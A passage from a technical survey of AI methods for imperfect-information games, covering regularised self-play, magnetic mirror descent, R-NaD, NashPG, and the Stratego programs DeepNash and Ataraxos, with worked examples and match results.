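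Safe solving needs this full set because each player's best action depends on what the opponent considers possible, which depends on what the opponent thinks the player considers possible, and so on. The situations linked by such chains form the common-knowledge set. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares to which their own pieces can move. Zhang and Sandholm calculate that one player's information set in this game can contain a billion positions, and the common-knowledge set 10¹⁸. They give an example of two quite different positions connected by nine steps of "I think that you think".

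The program Obscuro avoids listing this set. It keeps the positions that fit its own observations, usually no more than a million, and samples at most a few hundred of them for its search. It also includes positions that the opponent might believe possible if one of these were the true position, but ignores longer chains of such reasoning. It solves the resulting game with predictive CFR+ while expanding the tree, and estimates the values of new positions with the chess program Stockfish. Unlike the poker programs, it needs no precomputed policy or network trained for the game.

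The shortcut has no general safety guarantee, because a position that Obscuro ignores can affect which move is best. Zhang and Sandholm cite a counterexample in which an earlier version of the method makes a policy worse. Obscuro also plays the last iterate of predictive CFR+, for which no one has proved convergence. It randomises among at most three moves, which makes it more predictable, but it scored 70.2% in 1,000 games against a version without this limit.

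Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying skill. It then beat the top-ranked human 16–4. That player had one night to study the first ten games before playing the rest, which is much less opportunity to find weaknesses than an adversary trained against a frozen copy would have.

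## How regularisation makes self-play converge

CFR's guarantee covers the average policy, which is awkward to compute when the policy is a neural network. Regularised self-play is designed to make the last iterate converge, so that the newest policy can serve as the finished agent. Each player's objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, called the magnet. With this penalty, the policies spiral in to a fixed point instead of circling as described earlier. This point usually lies slightly off the equilibrium of the original game, so researchers also need a way to remove the error.

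A game with two actions per player shows both effects. Player 1 wins 2 points if both players choose their first action, wins 1 if both choose their second, and loses 1 if their choices differ. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses the first action with probability 0.4, and player 1 averages 0.2 points. The table shows results for two pairs of learners that start from the uniform policy. One pair uses Hedge, the multiplicative-weights method that spirals outwards in rock-paper-scissors, and the other uses Hedge with a penalty for leaving the uniform policy.

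| Round | Hedge: probability of first action (player 1, player 2) | Exploitability | With penalty: probability of first action (player 1, player 2) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.54, 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.53, 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.31, 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.49, 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.19, 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.48, 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.40, 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.49, 0.39 | 0.09 |

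After 20 rounds, the Hedge players' policies have gone most of the way round the equilibrium and are more exploitable than when they started. The penalised players' policies have almost stopped changing. They converge to probabilities of 0.489 and 0.391, which have an exploitability of 0.098.

### How the penalty damps the circling

The motion is easiest to follow in the log-odds of the first action, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the second action. The uniform policy has log-odds of 0. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 choose their first actions. Player 1's first action then earns 5q − 2 more than the second, and player 2's first action earns 2 − 5p more. If the players update continuously, their log-odds u and v change at these rates:

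player 1: 5q − 2 − αu

player 2: 2 − 5p − αv

Here α is the weight of the penalty. Without a penalty, player 1 shifts towards the first action whenever q is above 0.4, and player 2 does so whenever p is below 0.4. Player 1 therefore keeps shifting until player 2 has moved away from the first action, by which time player 1 has overshot. The same happens to player 2 a quarter of a cycle later. The terms −αu and −αv pull both players towards the uniform policy, more strongly the further they are from it. This pull applies in full in every round, unlike the fading penalty in the learning rules that Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied. It damps the circling, but it also moves the resting point.

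Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, wrote the penalty into the rewards of the game. If each player chooses once, and player i chooses aᵢ while the opponent j chooses aⱼ, player i's transformed reward is

rᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ) − α log( πᵢ(aᵢ) / ρᵢ(aᵢ) ) + α log( πⱼ(aⱼ) / ρⱼ(aⱼ) )

where r is the original reward, π the current policy and ρ the magnet. Suppose α is 1, the magnet is uniform, and a player chooses the first of two actions with probability 0.7. The player pays log(0.7/0.5), or 0.34, whenever the first action comes up, and receives 0.51 whenever the second does. The average cost is about 0.08. This average is the KL divergence KL(π, ρ), a measure of how much two policies differ that is zero only if they are identical. The last term pays each player whatever the opponent loses through the penalty, which keeps the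 game zero-sum. It does not depend on the player's own action, so it does not affect what the player learns to choose.

Perolat and colleagues proved convergence with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the solution and keeps falling everywhere else, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Their function is the KL divergence from the transformed game's equilibrium to the players' current policies, added up over both players. Its rate of change has two parts:

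- the total amount the players would gain by switching from the equilibrium to their current policies, each against an opponent who stays at the equilibrium. By the definition of an equilibrium, this cannot be positive.
- the divergence itself, multiplied by −α.

Without a penalty, the second part is zero, and the first is also zero if the equilibrium uses every action. The divergence then stays constant, so play keeps circling the equilibrium, as described earlier. With a penalty, the divergence shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), where t is time.

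The argument carries over to sequential games if one sums the divergences over all information sets, weighting each by the probability that the player's own equilibrium choices lead there. To keep the full rate, one must divide the penalty at each information set by the probability that chance and the opponent lead to it, which is impractical for a program that learns from sampled games. Perolat and colleagues therefore gave another version for two-player zero-sum games without the division. Its proven rate is still exponential, but slower if chance and the opponent rarely lead to some information sets. Both results assume continuous time and exact payoffs.

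### Magnetic mirror descent

The penalised learners in the table use magnetic mirror descent, which works in discrete steps. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, define the next policy as the π that maximises

Σ π(a) qₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The terms have the following roles:

- Σ π(a) qₜ(a) is the expected payoff, where qₜ(a) is what action a earns if both players otherwise keep their current policies.
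- α KL(π, ρ) is the penalty for being far from the magnet ρ. It determines where the process ends.
- (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) is a penalty for moving far from the current policy πₜ in one step. A larger step size η allows larger moves. This term is zero once the policy stops changing, so it affects the path but not the end point.

Without the magnet term, the update is the same as Hedge. With it, the solution is still a simple formula, in which the new probability of each action is proportional to

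[ πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(η qₜ(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

The table uses α = 1 and η = 1/4. In the first round, player 1's actions earn 0.5 and 0 against a uniform opponent. The log-odds of the first action become (1/4 × 0.5) / 1.25 = 0.1, so its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.525. Hedge would have raised the log-odds to 0.125.

### Quantal response equilibria

With a fixed uniform magnet, the process stops when each player chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^(q(a)/α). This is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. In a QRE, each player maximises their expected payoff plus α times the entropy of their own policy, given the other player's policy. Entropy, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how random a policy is and is highest for the uniform policy. The KL divergence from a uniform magnet equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the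 entropy, so penalising this divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

Players in a QRE choose better actions more often but play every action with positive probability. In the example with α = 1, the log-odds of choosing the first action equal its payoff minus that of the second. If player 2 chooses the first action with probability 0.391, this difference is 5 × 0.391 − 2 = −0.045 for player 1, who therefore chooses the first action with probability 0.489. The difference for player 2 is then 2 − 5 × 0.489, or about −0.44, which corresponds to the same probability of 0.391.

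Each player's best response is always to choose the second action. Player 1 then earns 1 − 2 × 0.391 = 0.218, and player 2 holds player 1 to 1 − 2 × 0.489 = 0.022. The exploitability is half the difference, or 0.098.

Sokota and colleagues proved that magnetic mirror descent reaches the QRE at an exponential rate. After t steps, the KL divergence from the QRE to the current policies is at most

1 / (1 + αη)^t

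times its starting value. The theorem requires a two-player zero-sum game, exact payoffs, simultaneous updates and a step size of at most α/L². For a game in which each player chooses once, L can be the largest payoff in absolute terms, which is 2 in the example. The largest step size that the theorem allows therefore shrinks with the penalty, as the next table shows.

| Weight α | Player 1's probability of first action | Player 2's probability of first action | Exploitability | Steps that guarantee a thousandfold reduction in divergence |
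|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.098 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.016 | 2,767 |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.002 | about 276,000 |

Making the penalty ten times smaller makes the QRE six to ten times less exploitable, but guaranteeing the same relative accuracy then takes about a hundred times as many steps. The error the penalty introduces also depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy is the equilibrium, so a uniform magnet introduces no error at any penalty weight.

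### Shrinking the penalty or moving the magnet

One way to remove the error is to reduce α gradually during training, which is called annealing. A strong penalty at the start brings the players close to the equilibrium quickly, and the resting point then moves towards the equilibrium as the penalty weakens. If the penalty becomes too weak, it may no longer prevent circling. Perolat and colleagues trained a neural network on Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, and reduced α exponentially from 1 to various final values. The best final value was 0.05, which gave an exploitability of 0.05 chips. With lower values, training sometimes diverged.

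The alternative keeps α large and moves the magnet. Perolat and colleagues proposed a procedure with three steps, later named Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) and used to train the Stratego program DeepNash:

1. Transform the rewards by adding the penalty for leaving the current magnet.
2. Let the players learn until they converge to the equilibrium of the transformed game.
3. Replace the magnet with this solution, and return to step 1.

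If the magnet is already an equilibrium of the original game, the players have no reason to leave it and the penalty there is zero. Even a strong penalty therefore doesn't prevent the procedure from reaching an exact equilibrium. The table shows this for the example game, with α = 1 throughout and divergence measured from the original game's equilibrium.

| Magnet replacements | Player 1's probability of first action | Player 2's probability of first action | Divergence | Exploitability |
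|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0403 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.0160 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.0066 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.0027 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 0.391 | 0.0011 | 0.041 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.0005 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.398 | below 0.0001 | 0.002 |

The solutions still circle the equilibrium, but each one is closer than the last. At the rate that Sokota and colleagues proved, ten rounds of 31 steps each would bring exploitability to about 0.002. With a fixed magnet, reaching the same exploitability requires a weight of about 0.01 and hundreds of thousands of steps. Both figures come from theoretical guarantees, and magnetic mirror descent often converges with larger steps than the theorem allows.

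R-NaD puts the penalty in the rewards, while magnetic mirror descent puts it in the policy update. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) contrasts R-NaD, which reaches a Nash equilibrium, with magnetic mirror descent, which has a guarantee only for a QRE. This difference comes from the magnet, not from where the penalty is applied. In a game where each player chooses once, both methods reach the same point if the magnet is fixed, and magnetic mirror descent can also use a moving magnet.

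### Why a moving magnet reaches the equilibrium

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, proved that repeated magnetic mirror descent with a moving magnet converges to a Nash equilibrium. Let m be the current magnet, z the solution of the penalised game, and e an equilibrium of the original game. D(e, m) is the divergence from e to m, added up over both players. The proof runs as follows:

1. At z, no player gains by moving towards e, once the penalty is included.
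2. At e, no player gains by moving towards z in the original game.
3. Adding these two conditions cancels the payoffs, because the game is zero-sum. What remains is a condition on the penalty, which says that the direction from z to e does not lead back towards m.
4. A generalisation of Pythagoras's theorem then gives D(e, m) ≥ D(e, z) + D(z, m).

Each round therefore brings the players closer to every equilibrium that the theorem covers, by at least the size of their move, measured as the divergence between the old magnet and the new one. In the first round of the example, the divergence from the equilibrium falls from 0.040 to 0.016, and the players move by 0.024. Since the starting divergence is finite, the moves must shrink towards zero. If the players don't move in a round, the penalty exerts no pull at the solution. No player can then gain by changing strategy in the original game,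 so the solution is an equilibrium.

Yu and colleagues point out that this outer loop is an instance of the Bregman proximal-point method, which dates from the 1990s. Their theorem does not specify how many rounds are needed, and it assumes that the players solve each round exactly. With KL divergence as the penalty, it also requires an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every complete plan of play. Kuhn poker fails this condition because no equilibrium policy folds a king or calls a bet with a jack, and most other games with plainly bad actions fail it too. Measuring distance by squared differences in probability would remove the requirement, but practical programs use KL divergence.

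The earlier proof by Perolat and colleagues has a similar limitation. It covers sequential games and a wider class than two-player zero-sum ones, but it requires all equilibria to give every action positive probability. They conjectured that the result holds without this condition.

Sokota and colleagues tested annealing and a moving magnet on Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, the bluffing game Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and a 2×2 version of Dark Hex, a connection game with hidden moves. They moved the magnet a twentieth of the way towards the current policy after every step instead of waiting for convergence. They had no proof for either approach, but both converged and did about as well as CFR or better, though CFR+ was the best overall. The moving magnet was sometimes much faster than annealing. In Leduc, magnetic mirror descent needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to match the best result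 that Perolat and colleagues had reached in 200,000.

### Policies that choose action by action

A neural network usually outputs action probabilities for one information set at a time, but most proofs for discrete steps concern policies in a different form. Yu and colleagues assign a probability to every complete plan, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game. Sokota and colleagues use the sequence form, which assigns a number to every sequence of the player's own actions. For example, if the first player in Kuhn poker passes with a queen half the time and then calls a bet two-thirds of the time, the sequence "pass, then call" has the value 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The sequence form needs only about as many numbers as there are actions across all information sets.

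Both forms make the expected payoff linear in each player's numbers, which the proofs require. If a player instead adjusts the probabilities of passing and calling separately, the payoff contains their product and is no longer linear. The value of passing then depends on how the player will act later, which is changing at the same time.

Sokota and colleagues also applied their update separately at every information set. In all four small games, it converged to an agent QRE, where the policy at each information set satisfies the QRE condition on its own. The divergence shrank at a roughly exponential rate over long stretches, though it did not fall at every step. They note that neither their theorem nor that of Perolat and colleagues covers discrete updates of this kind in sequential games. The following table separates the proofs from the experiments.

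| Method | Form of the policy | Magnet | Converges to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed rewards in continuous time | actions at each information set | fixed | penalised equilibrium | proof, with a rate |
| R-NaD with exact solutions | actions at each information set | moving | Nash equilibrium | proof if all equilibria use every action |
| Magnetic mirror descent | sequence form | fixed | QRE | proof, with a rate |
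| Magnetic mirror descent | actions at each information set | fixed | agent QRE | experiments in four small games |
| Magnetic mirror descent | actions at each information set | fixed with annealing, or moving | near Nash equilibrium | experiments in the same games |
| Repeated magnetic mirror descent | complete plans | moving | Nash equilibrium | proof if an equilibrium uses every plan |

Neural networks add further errors because they learn from sampled games and only approximate the exact updated policy. Yu and colleagues state that the network version of their method, Nash Policy Gradient (NashPG), has no convergence guarantee. The network version stops each round after a fixed number of updates. It also sums KL penalties over the information sets reached in play, so the penalty's strength at each set depends on how often both players' choices lead there. They make the same point about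 R-NaD, whose theorem assumes an exact solution in every round and so does not cover networks trained with it.

### How PPO resembles magnetic mirror descent

Policy gradient methods play games with the current policy and then raise the probability of actions that did better than expected. An action's advantage is its return minus the average return predicted for that situation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes several updates from each batch of games, and its objective stops rewarding changes to the policy beyond a set limit during those updates.

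For each action in the batch, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. It then clips the ratio, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. If an action with probability 0.2 did well, raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.24. Many versions also add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random so that it keeps trying different actions.

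These parts correspond closely to the three terms of magnetic mirror descent:

| Magnetic mirror descent | PPO |
|---|---|
| expected payoff of the new policy | probability ratio times advantage |
| penalty for leaving a uniform magnet | entropy bonus |
| penalty for leaving the current policy | clipping |

Using advantages instead of payoffs doesn't change the best choice, because it subtracts the same amount from every action's payoff. The entropy bonus is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from a uniform magnet. Clipping is a looser match, because it has no effect while the ratio stays within its limits and only removes the incentive to go beyond them. Another version of PPO replaces clipping with a KL penalty, but it measures the divergence from the old policy to the new one, the reverse of magnetic mirror descent. Sokota and colleagues cite experiments on simulated robots in which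 the direction made little difference.

The neural version reverses this KL penalty in an existing PPO program and reduces both α and the step size over time. The size of the penalties seems to matter a great deal. In two games with hidden moves, PPO with a software library's default settings was more exploitable than random play, while the modified version was far less exploitable than both. Even if PPO followed the update perfectly, an entropy bonus of constant size would leave the same kind of error as any fixed magnet.

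### What NashPG achieved in practice

NashPG combines PPO with a moving magnet. It keeps a frozen copy of the network as the magnet, penalises the policy's KL divergence from that copy, and replaces the copy after a fixed number of updates. Yu and colleagues report that their code differs from ordinary self-play PPO by only about 20 lines. In most of their tests, they replaced the magnet every 10,000 updates for 25 rounds, a total of 250,000 updates. They gave magnetic mirror descent the same total.

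The first experiment varied the weight of the penalty in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. Exploitability was lowest at intermediate weights for NashPG, R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent. When the penalty was too weak, noise from the sampled games disrupted learning in all three. A strong penalty pulled magnetic mirror descent away from the equilibrium, as in the worked example. In NashPG and R-NaD, whose magnets move, it mainly reduced the progress made in each round, so they had not finished converging when training ended. NashPG showed no sign of divergence at weights of 0.2 or more.

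Yu and colleagues then used a weight of 0.2 for all three methods. NashPG usually ended with lower exploitability than magnetic mirror descent in the games where they could calculate it exactly, though the two were about equal in Kuhn poker. This supports the idea that moving the magnet removes the error caused by a fixed one. It does not show that a moving magnet beats annealing the weight, because the weight was held constant.

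The researchers also played the trained agents against each other in three larger games, with 1,024 games for each of five training runs. In two-player no-limit hold'em, NashPG beat magnetic mirror descent by almost five times the standard deviation between runs. In Liar's Dice with five six-sided dice and in Battleship, the margin was within one standard deviation of zero.

NashPG also did better than R-NaD in most of the tests, although both use a moving magnet. Yu and colleagues suspected that the cause was R-NaD's update rule, neural replicator dynamics, which is a network version of Hedge. They kept R-NaD's transformed rewards and moving magnet but trained the network with PPO instead. This sometimes made results worse in Kuhn and Leduc poker, but it closed much of the gap to NashPG in the larger games, and in some of them the modified R-NaD performed about as well as NashPG.

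## Agents trained by regularised self-play in Stratego and other large games

NashPG was tested mainly in games small enough for its exploitability to be calculated. Researchers have also used regularised self-play in much larger games, most successfully in the board game Stratego. DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego in 2022, and Ataraxos beat the game's most successful human player in 2025. The game is too large for anyone to compute an exact best response, so most of the evidence about these programs' weaknesses comes from matches. Opponents tried much harder to find weaknesses in some matches than in others.

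### Why poker methods fail in Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows of a 10 × 10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. Moving onto an opposing piece reveals both pieces and usually removes the lower-ranked one, or both if their ranks are equal. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move.

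A Stratego player can arrange the pieces in about 1.4 × 10³³ ways, so no program could store a probability and a value for each arrangement, as DeepStack did for the 1,326 hands in hold'em. The game is also too large for tables of regrets. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that the game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, and note that researchers have run table-based versions of CFR on games with up to 10¹⁴ information sets.

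Neural versions of CFR such as Deep CFR and DREAM do not need a table of regrets, but they perform poorly in long games. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained Ataraxos on self-play games that averaged almost 1,300 moves. Policy gradient methods can learn from complete games of this length without large importance weights, because they update each decision about as often as it comes up in play.

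### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash is a neural network trained with R-NaD, the method with a moving magnet. Its input includes its own pieces, the types each opposing piece could still be, and the last 40 moves. The network first places its pieces one at a time. During play, it makes two choices per turn: which piece to move and where to move it.

DeepNash trained by playing complete games against itself, with a penalty weight of 0.2. After every 10,000 to 100,000 updates, the current policy became the new magnet. The program blended the old and new magnets over the first half of each period so the rewards never changed suddenly. Training used 1,024 nodes of Google's TPU chips and about 5.5 billion games.

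The trained network still made occasional blunders. Its output layer gives every legal action a positive probability, so even terrible moves come up now and then. An opponent can take advantage of this by avoiding battles and making harmless moves until a blunder comes. If the network had a 0.1% chance of blundering on each turn, it would blunder at least once in 63% of games in which it had 1,000 turns. Perolat and colleagues added several corrections:

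- During play, the program discards every action with a probability below 3% and rounds the remaining probabilities to multiples of 1/16. The final stage of training used similar rounding.
- It looks two moves ahead for obvious mistakes. If a move would leave DeepNash clearly worse off even with the most favourable arrangement of the opponent's hidden pieces, the program removes it.
- It assumes that certain pieces always attack when they can. For example, if a hidden piece passes up a chance to capture the marshal, the highest-ranked piece, the program concludes that it is not the spy, the one piece that can capture a marshal by attacking it.
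- It limits repeated threats against the same piece, and it tells the network that a draw for lack of battles is closer than it really is. Both changes discourage stalling.

The lookahead and the assumption about attacks did not significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy of itself without them. The developers added the lookahead after Vincent de Boer, a former three-time world champion who worked on the project, found that successive versions still made obvious mistakes. Self-play had left weaknesses that a strong human could find but that matches between copies did not reveal. The corrections may also introduce weaknesses, since an opponent who knew about the assumption about attacks could deliberately pass up a capture to mislead the program.

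### DeepNash's results

DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight Stratego programs. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website where people play Stratego, and placed third in both the site's yearly and all-time rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as an approximate equilibrium that is robust against opponents who try to exploit it. They support this with match results and the theory behind R-NaD, but do not estimate how far DeepNash is from equilibrium. They say that even estimating a best response during training would be computationally intractable in Stratego.

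Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon games were a weak test. Most strong players had left the site by then, and its final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. DeepNash's opponents did not know that they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes that programs make. Nor did they know that its policy was fixed, so a weakness found in one game would still be there in the next. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it. Although Sokota and colleagues developed a competing program, these results support their criticism. They asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

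### How Ataraxos learns

Ataraxos uses a setup network to place its 40 pieces one at a time and a separate move network to play the game. Both learn from the outcomes of the same games. An entropy bonus keeps the setup network's arrangements varied. The move network is regularised towards a fixed policy, called the magnet, that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random.

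Both networks use PPO's clipped objective with an added penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the games, so each update closely resembles a step of magnetic mirror descent. Ataraxos gradually weakens the penalty, whereas DeepNash moved the magnet. The theorem for magnetic mirror descent requires smaller steps as the penalty shrinks, and the training schedule follows the same principle. Over about 42,000 rounds, the penalty on the move network fell from 0.05 to 0.002, and its learning rate fell by a factor of 20. This schedule allowed fast early progress and kept the policies from cycling later.

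Sokota and colleagues compare the penalty to a reserve of energy. The agent remained weak when they reduced the penalty too slowly. When they reduced it too fast, the agent improved rapidly at first, but its play became too predictable. It then had little capacity left to learn and was often easy to exploit. They give no exploitability figures for these agents, but the remark shows that an agent can become stronger in matches while becoming easier for a purpose-built opponent to beat.

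Ataraxos was much cheaper to train than DeepNash. Its two playing networks trained for a week on 16 H100 graphics processors, and a third network, used for search, trained for four days on four H100s. Sokota and colleagues put the total cost below $8,000, and estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. Ataraxos also needed about a thirtieth as many games. Part of this saving came from training the move network only on the moves whose results differed most from its predictions, at most a quarter of the total.

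### Search as one more training update

DeepNash does almost no search during play. Ataraxos samples likely arrangements from its third network, the belief network, which learned from self-play games to predict the types of an opponent's hidden pieces. For each move, the program takes the following steps:

1. It samples possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces from the belief network.
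2. It tries every legal move with each sampled arrangement, then lets the move network play both sides until 40 moves have been made. It does this 1,000 times in total.
3. It estimates the value of each legal move by averaging the network's predictions for the positions reached.
4. It uses these values to perform one step of magnetic mirror descent on the current decision, and draws its move from the resulting policy.

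This approach is called update equivalence, because the search does the same thing as another training update but applies it to a single decision. The new probability of each move a is proportional to

[ e^(q(a)) × ρ(a)^0.002 × π(a)^0.02 ]^(1/0.022)

where q is the estimated value, ρ the magnet and π the move network's policy. Values range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Suppose the network and the magnet both give two moves equal probability, and the search finds that one is better by 0.02, which is one percentage point of winning chances. The search then plays the better move 71% of the time.

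Sokota and colleagues measured how many Elo points each part of the search contributes. A 100-point lead on this rating scale corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2095 |
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search without the pull towards the magnet | 2174 |
| Search with beliefs that assume random play | 2148 |
| Search without the pull towards the move network | 1733 |

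Without the pull towards the move network, Ataraxos played much worse with search than without it. In the sampled games, the opponent moves as Ataraxos would, so an unrestrained search finds moves that work only against Ataraxos's own policy. The belief network's estimates also rest on the assumption that the opponent's earlier moves followed that policy, as in unsafe subgame solving in poker. The two penalties limit how much the search can change the policy, but they do not correct mistaken beliefs about an unusual opponent.

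### The match against Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer has won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the world ranking. He was among the players who beat DeepNash in 2023. In his match against Ataraxos, he lost 15 games, drew 4 and won 1.

Sokota and colleagues designed the match to give him a chance to find weaknesses. They told him in advance that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play, so anything that worked once could work again. They spread the 20 games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. De Boer considered the arrangement a large handicap for the program.

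If the players were equally strong and the games independent, a given side would have about a 0.03% chance of winning at least 15 of 16 decisive games. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer changed his approach as he learned. The match still shows that a top player who tried to exploit Ataraxos could not do so within 20 games. It is much better evidence about exploitability than DeepNash's games on Gravon.

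Ataraxos also played 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship in August, winning 38 and losing 2. These opponents had a wider range of styles, but each had less chance to learn how the program played.

Players found Ataraxos hard to read. It arranged its pieces less predictably than human experts do, and it left its flag without a full ring of bombs about a third of the time. It also used bluffs that people considered too risky.

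### Longer matches in Barrage Stratego

Barrage is a faster version of Stratego with eight pieces per side. Sokota and colleagues trained another version of Ataraxos for it and arranged four series of 50 games against three players, each a two-time Barrage world champion. The players also knew that the program would not adapt. The first three series used the policy network without search, because the belief network was still training. The score counts a draw as half a win.

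| Opponent (world rank) | Ataraxos version | Wins | Losses | Draws | Ataraxos's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4th) | without search | 29 | 17 | 4 | 62% |
| Sébastien Crot (3rd) | without search | 36 | 12 | 2 | 74% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1st) | without search | 26 | 21 | 3 | 55% |
| Pim Niemeijer (1st) | with search | 31 | 14 | 5 | 67% |

Ataraxos won every series, but the first one against Niemeijer was close. A player only as strong as Niemeijer would do at least as well against him in more than a quarter of such series. Niemeijer did worse in the second series, even though he had already played 50 games against the same setup network and a similar style of play. The addition of search may have fixed weaknesses he had found, or it may have made the program stronger overall. A second series against the unchanged network would have shown more clearly how much he could gain from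 experience.

### Self-play without a moving magnet in Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base. They see only their own territory and the squares next to it, though a scoreboard shows each player's total land and army. Players move at the same time, twice a second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the two-player version with ordinary PPO and an entropy bonus that shrank during training. The agent played only against its current self, never against earlier versions, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

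At first, the agent almost never found the enemy general by chance, so it had little to learn from. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the two generals 2 to 6 squares apart and increased the distance in stages to at least 17, as in the real game. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

The same frozen agent then played on the game's public ladder for two months. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. Against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, it won 189 games and lost 67. It beat shimatetsu, the other top-rated human, 32 games to 18. These totals include a few games played after the two months.

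Mithraaaa had 256 games to learn the agent's habits, many more than Niemeijer had in Stratego, and still won only 26% of them. But rated ladder games are not a dedicated search for exploits, and half a second per move leaves players little time to try unusual plans. Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman based on these results, which is a claim about playing strength, and do not measure its exploitability.

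Straka and colleagues do suggest one reason why the agent might be robust. Like Ataraxos, it plays with a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. They suspect that this average retains good responses to opponents that the newest network no longer faces in self-play. After the early rounds, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the newest one in direct matches. This supports using the average, but does not show that a purpose-built opponent would find the averaged network harder to beat. The guarantee for average policies does not extend to averaged parameters.

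In earlier work on Generals.io, developers found that training a program on wins and losses alone led to an overly aggressive, exploitable style, so they added rewards for intermediate progress. Straka and colleagues' agent reached the top of the ladder without such rewards. They found that the extra rewards sped up early training, but the advantage shrank as training went on.

### Reinforcement learning during play

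Ataraxos's search updates its policy only once per decision, which limits how much it can gain from extra computing time. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) instead continue training the network on the part of the game that play has reached. Their program makes many updates before it chooses a move, and after the game it restores the original network, called the blueprint.

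The first of the two main approaches they tested is a neural version of resolving, the safe method used in poker. A small temporary network chooses for the opponent between entering the subgame and taking the fixed payoff, so the program never has to list all the hidden states. The guarantee for resolving requires correct payoffs and an exact solution, but the program only estimates the payoffs and stops training after a limited time.

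The second approach assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, as in unsafe solving, but uses the blueprint as a fixed magnet. Kubicek and colleagues proved a bound on the damage this can do when the program retrains on a whole game. In terms of exploitability averaged over the two seats, the new policies have an exploitability of at most

e + R × √(2e / α)

where e is the blueprint's exploitability, R the largest payoff in absolute terms and α the weight of the penalty. The players accept the penalty for leaving the blueprint only if they can gain by doing so. If the blueprint is nearly unexploitable, they have little to gain, so they stay close to it, and policies that differ only slightly have similar exploitability.

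The bound is useful only for very good blueprints. With payoffs of at most 1 and a penalty weight of 0.2, it allows a blueprint's exploitability to rise from 0.01 to 0.33, or from 0.0001 to about 0.03. When the program retrains on one subgame, the bound applies only within that subgame, given the assumed beliefs, so exploitability in the full game can rise further. Kubicek and colleagues note that Ataraxos's search takes a single step whose size limits the damage, but that the search can still increase exploitability in the worst case.

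Their tests on rock-paper-scissors and a version of matching pennies show why the magnet has to stay fixed. Both blueprints were close to equilibrium, and the policies stayed close when the magnet was fixed. When it moved, they drifted towards a best response to the blueprint, which another opponent could exploit. In a subgame with fixed beliefs about the opponent, the fixed magnet is the only thing that stops the program from relying too heavily on those beliefs.

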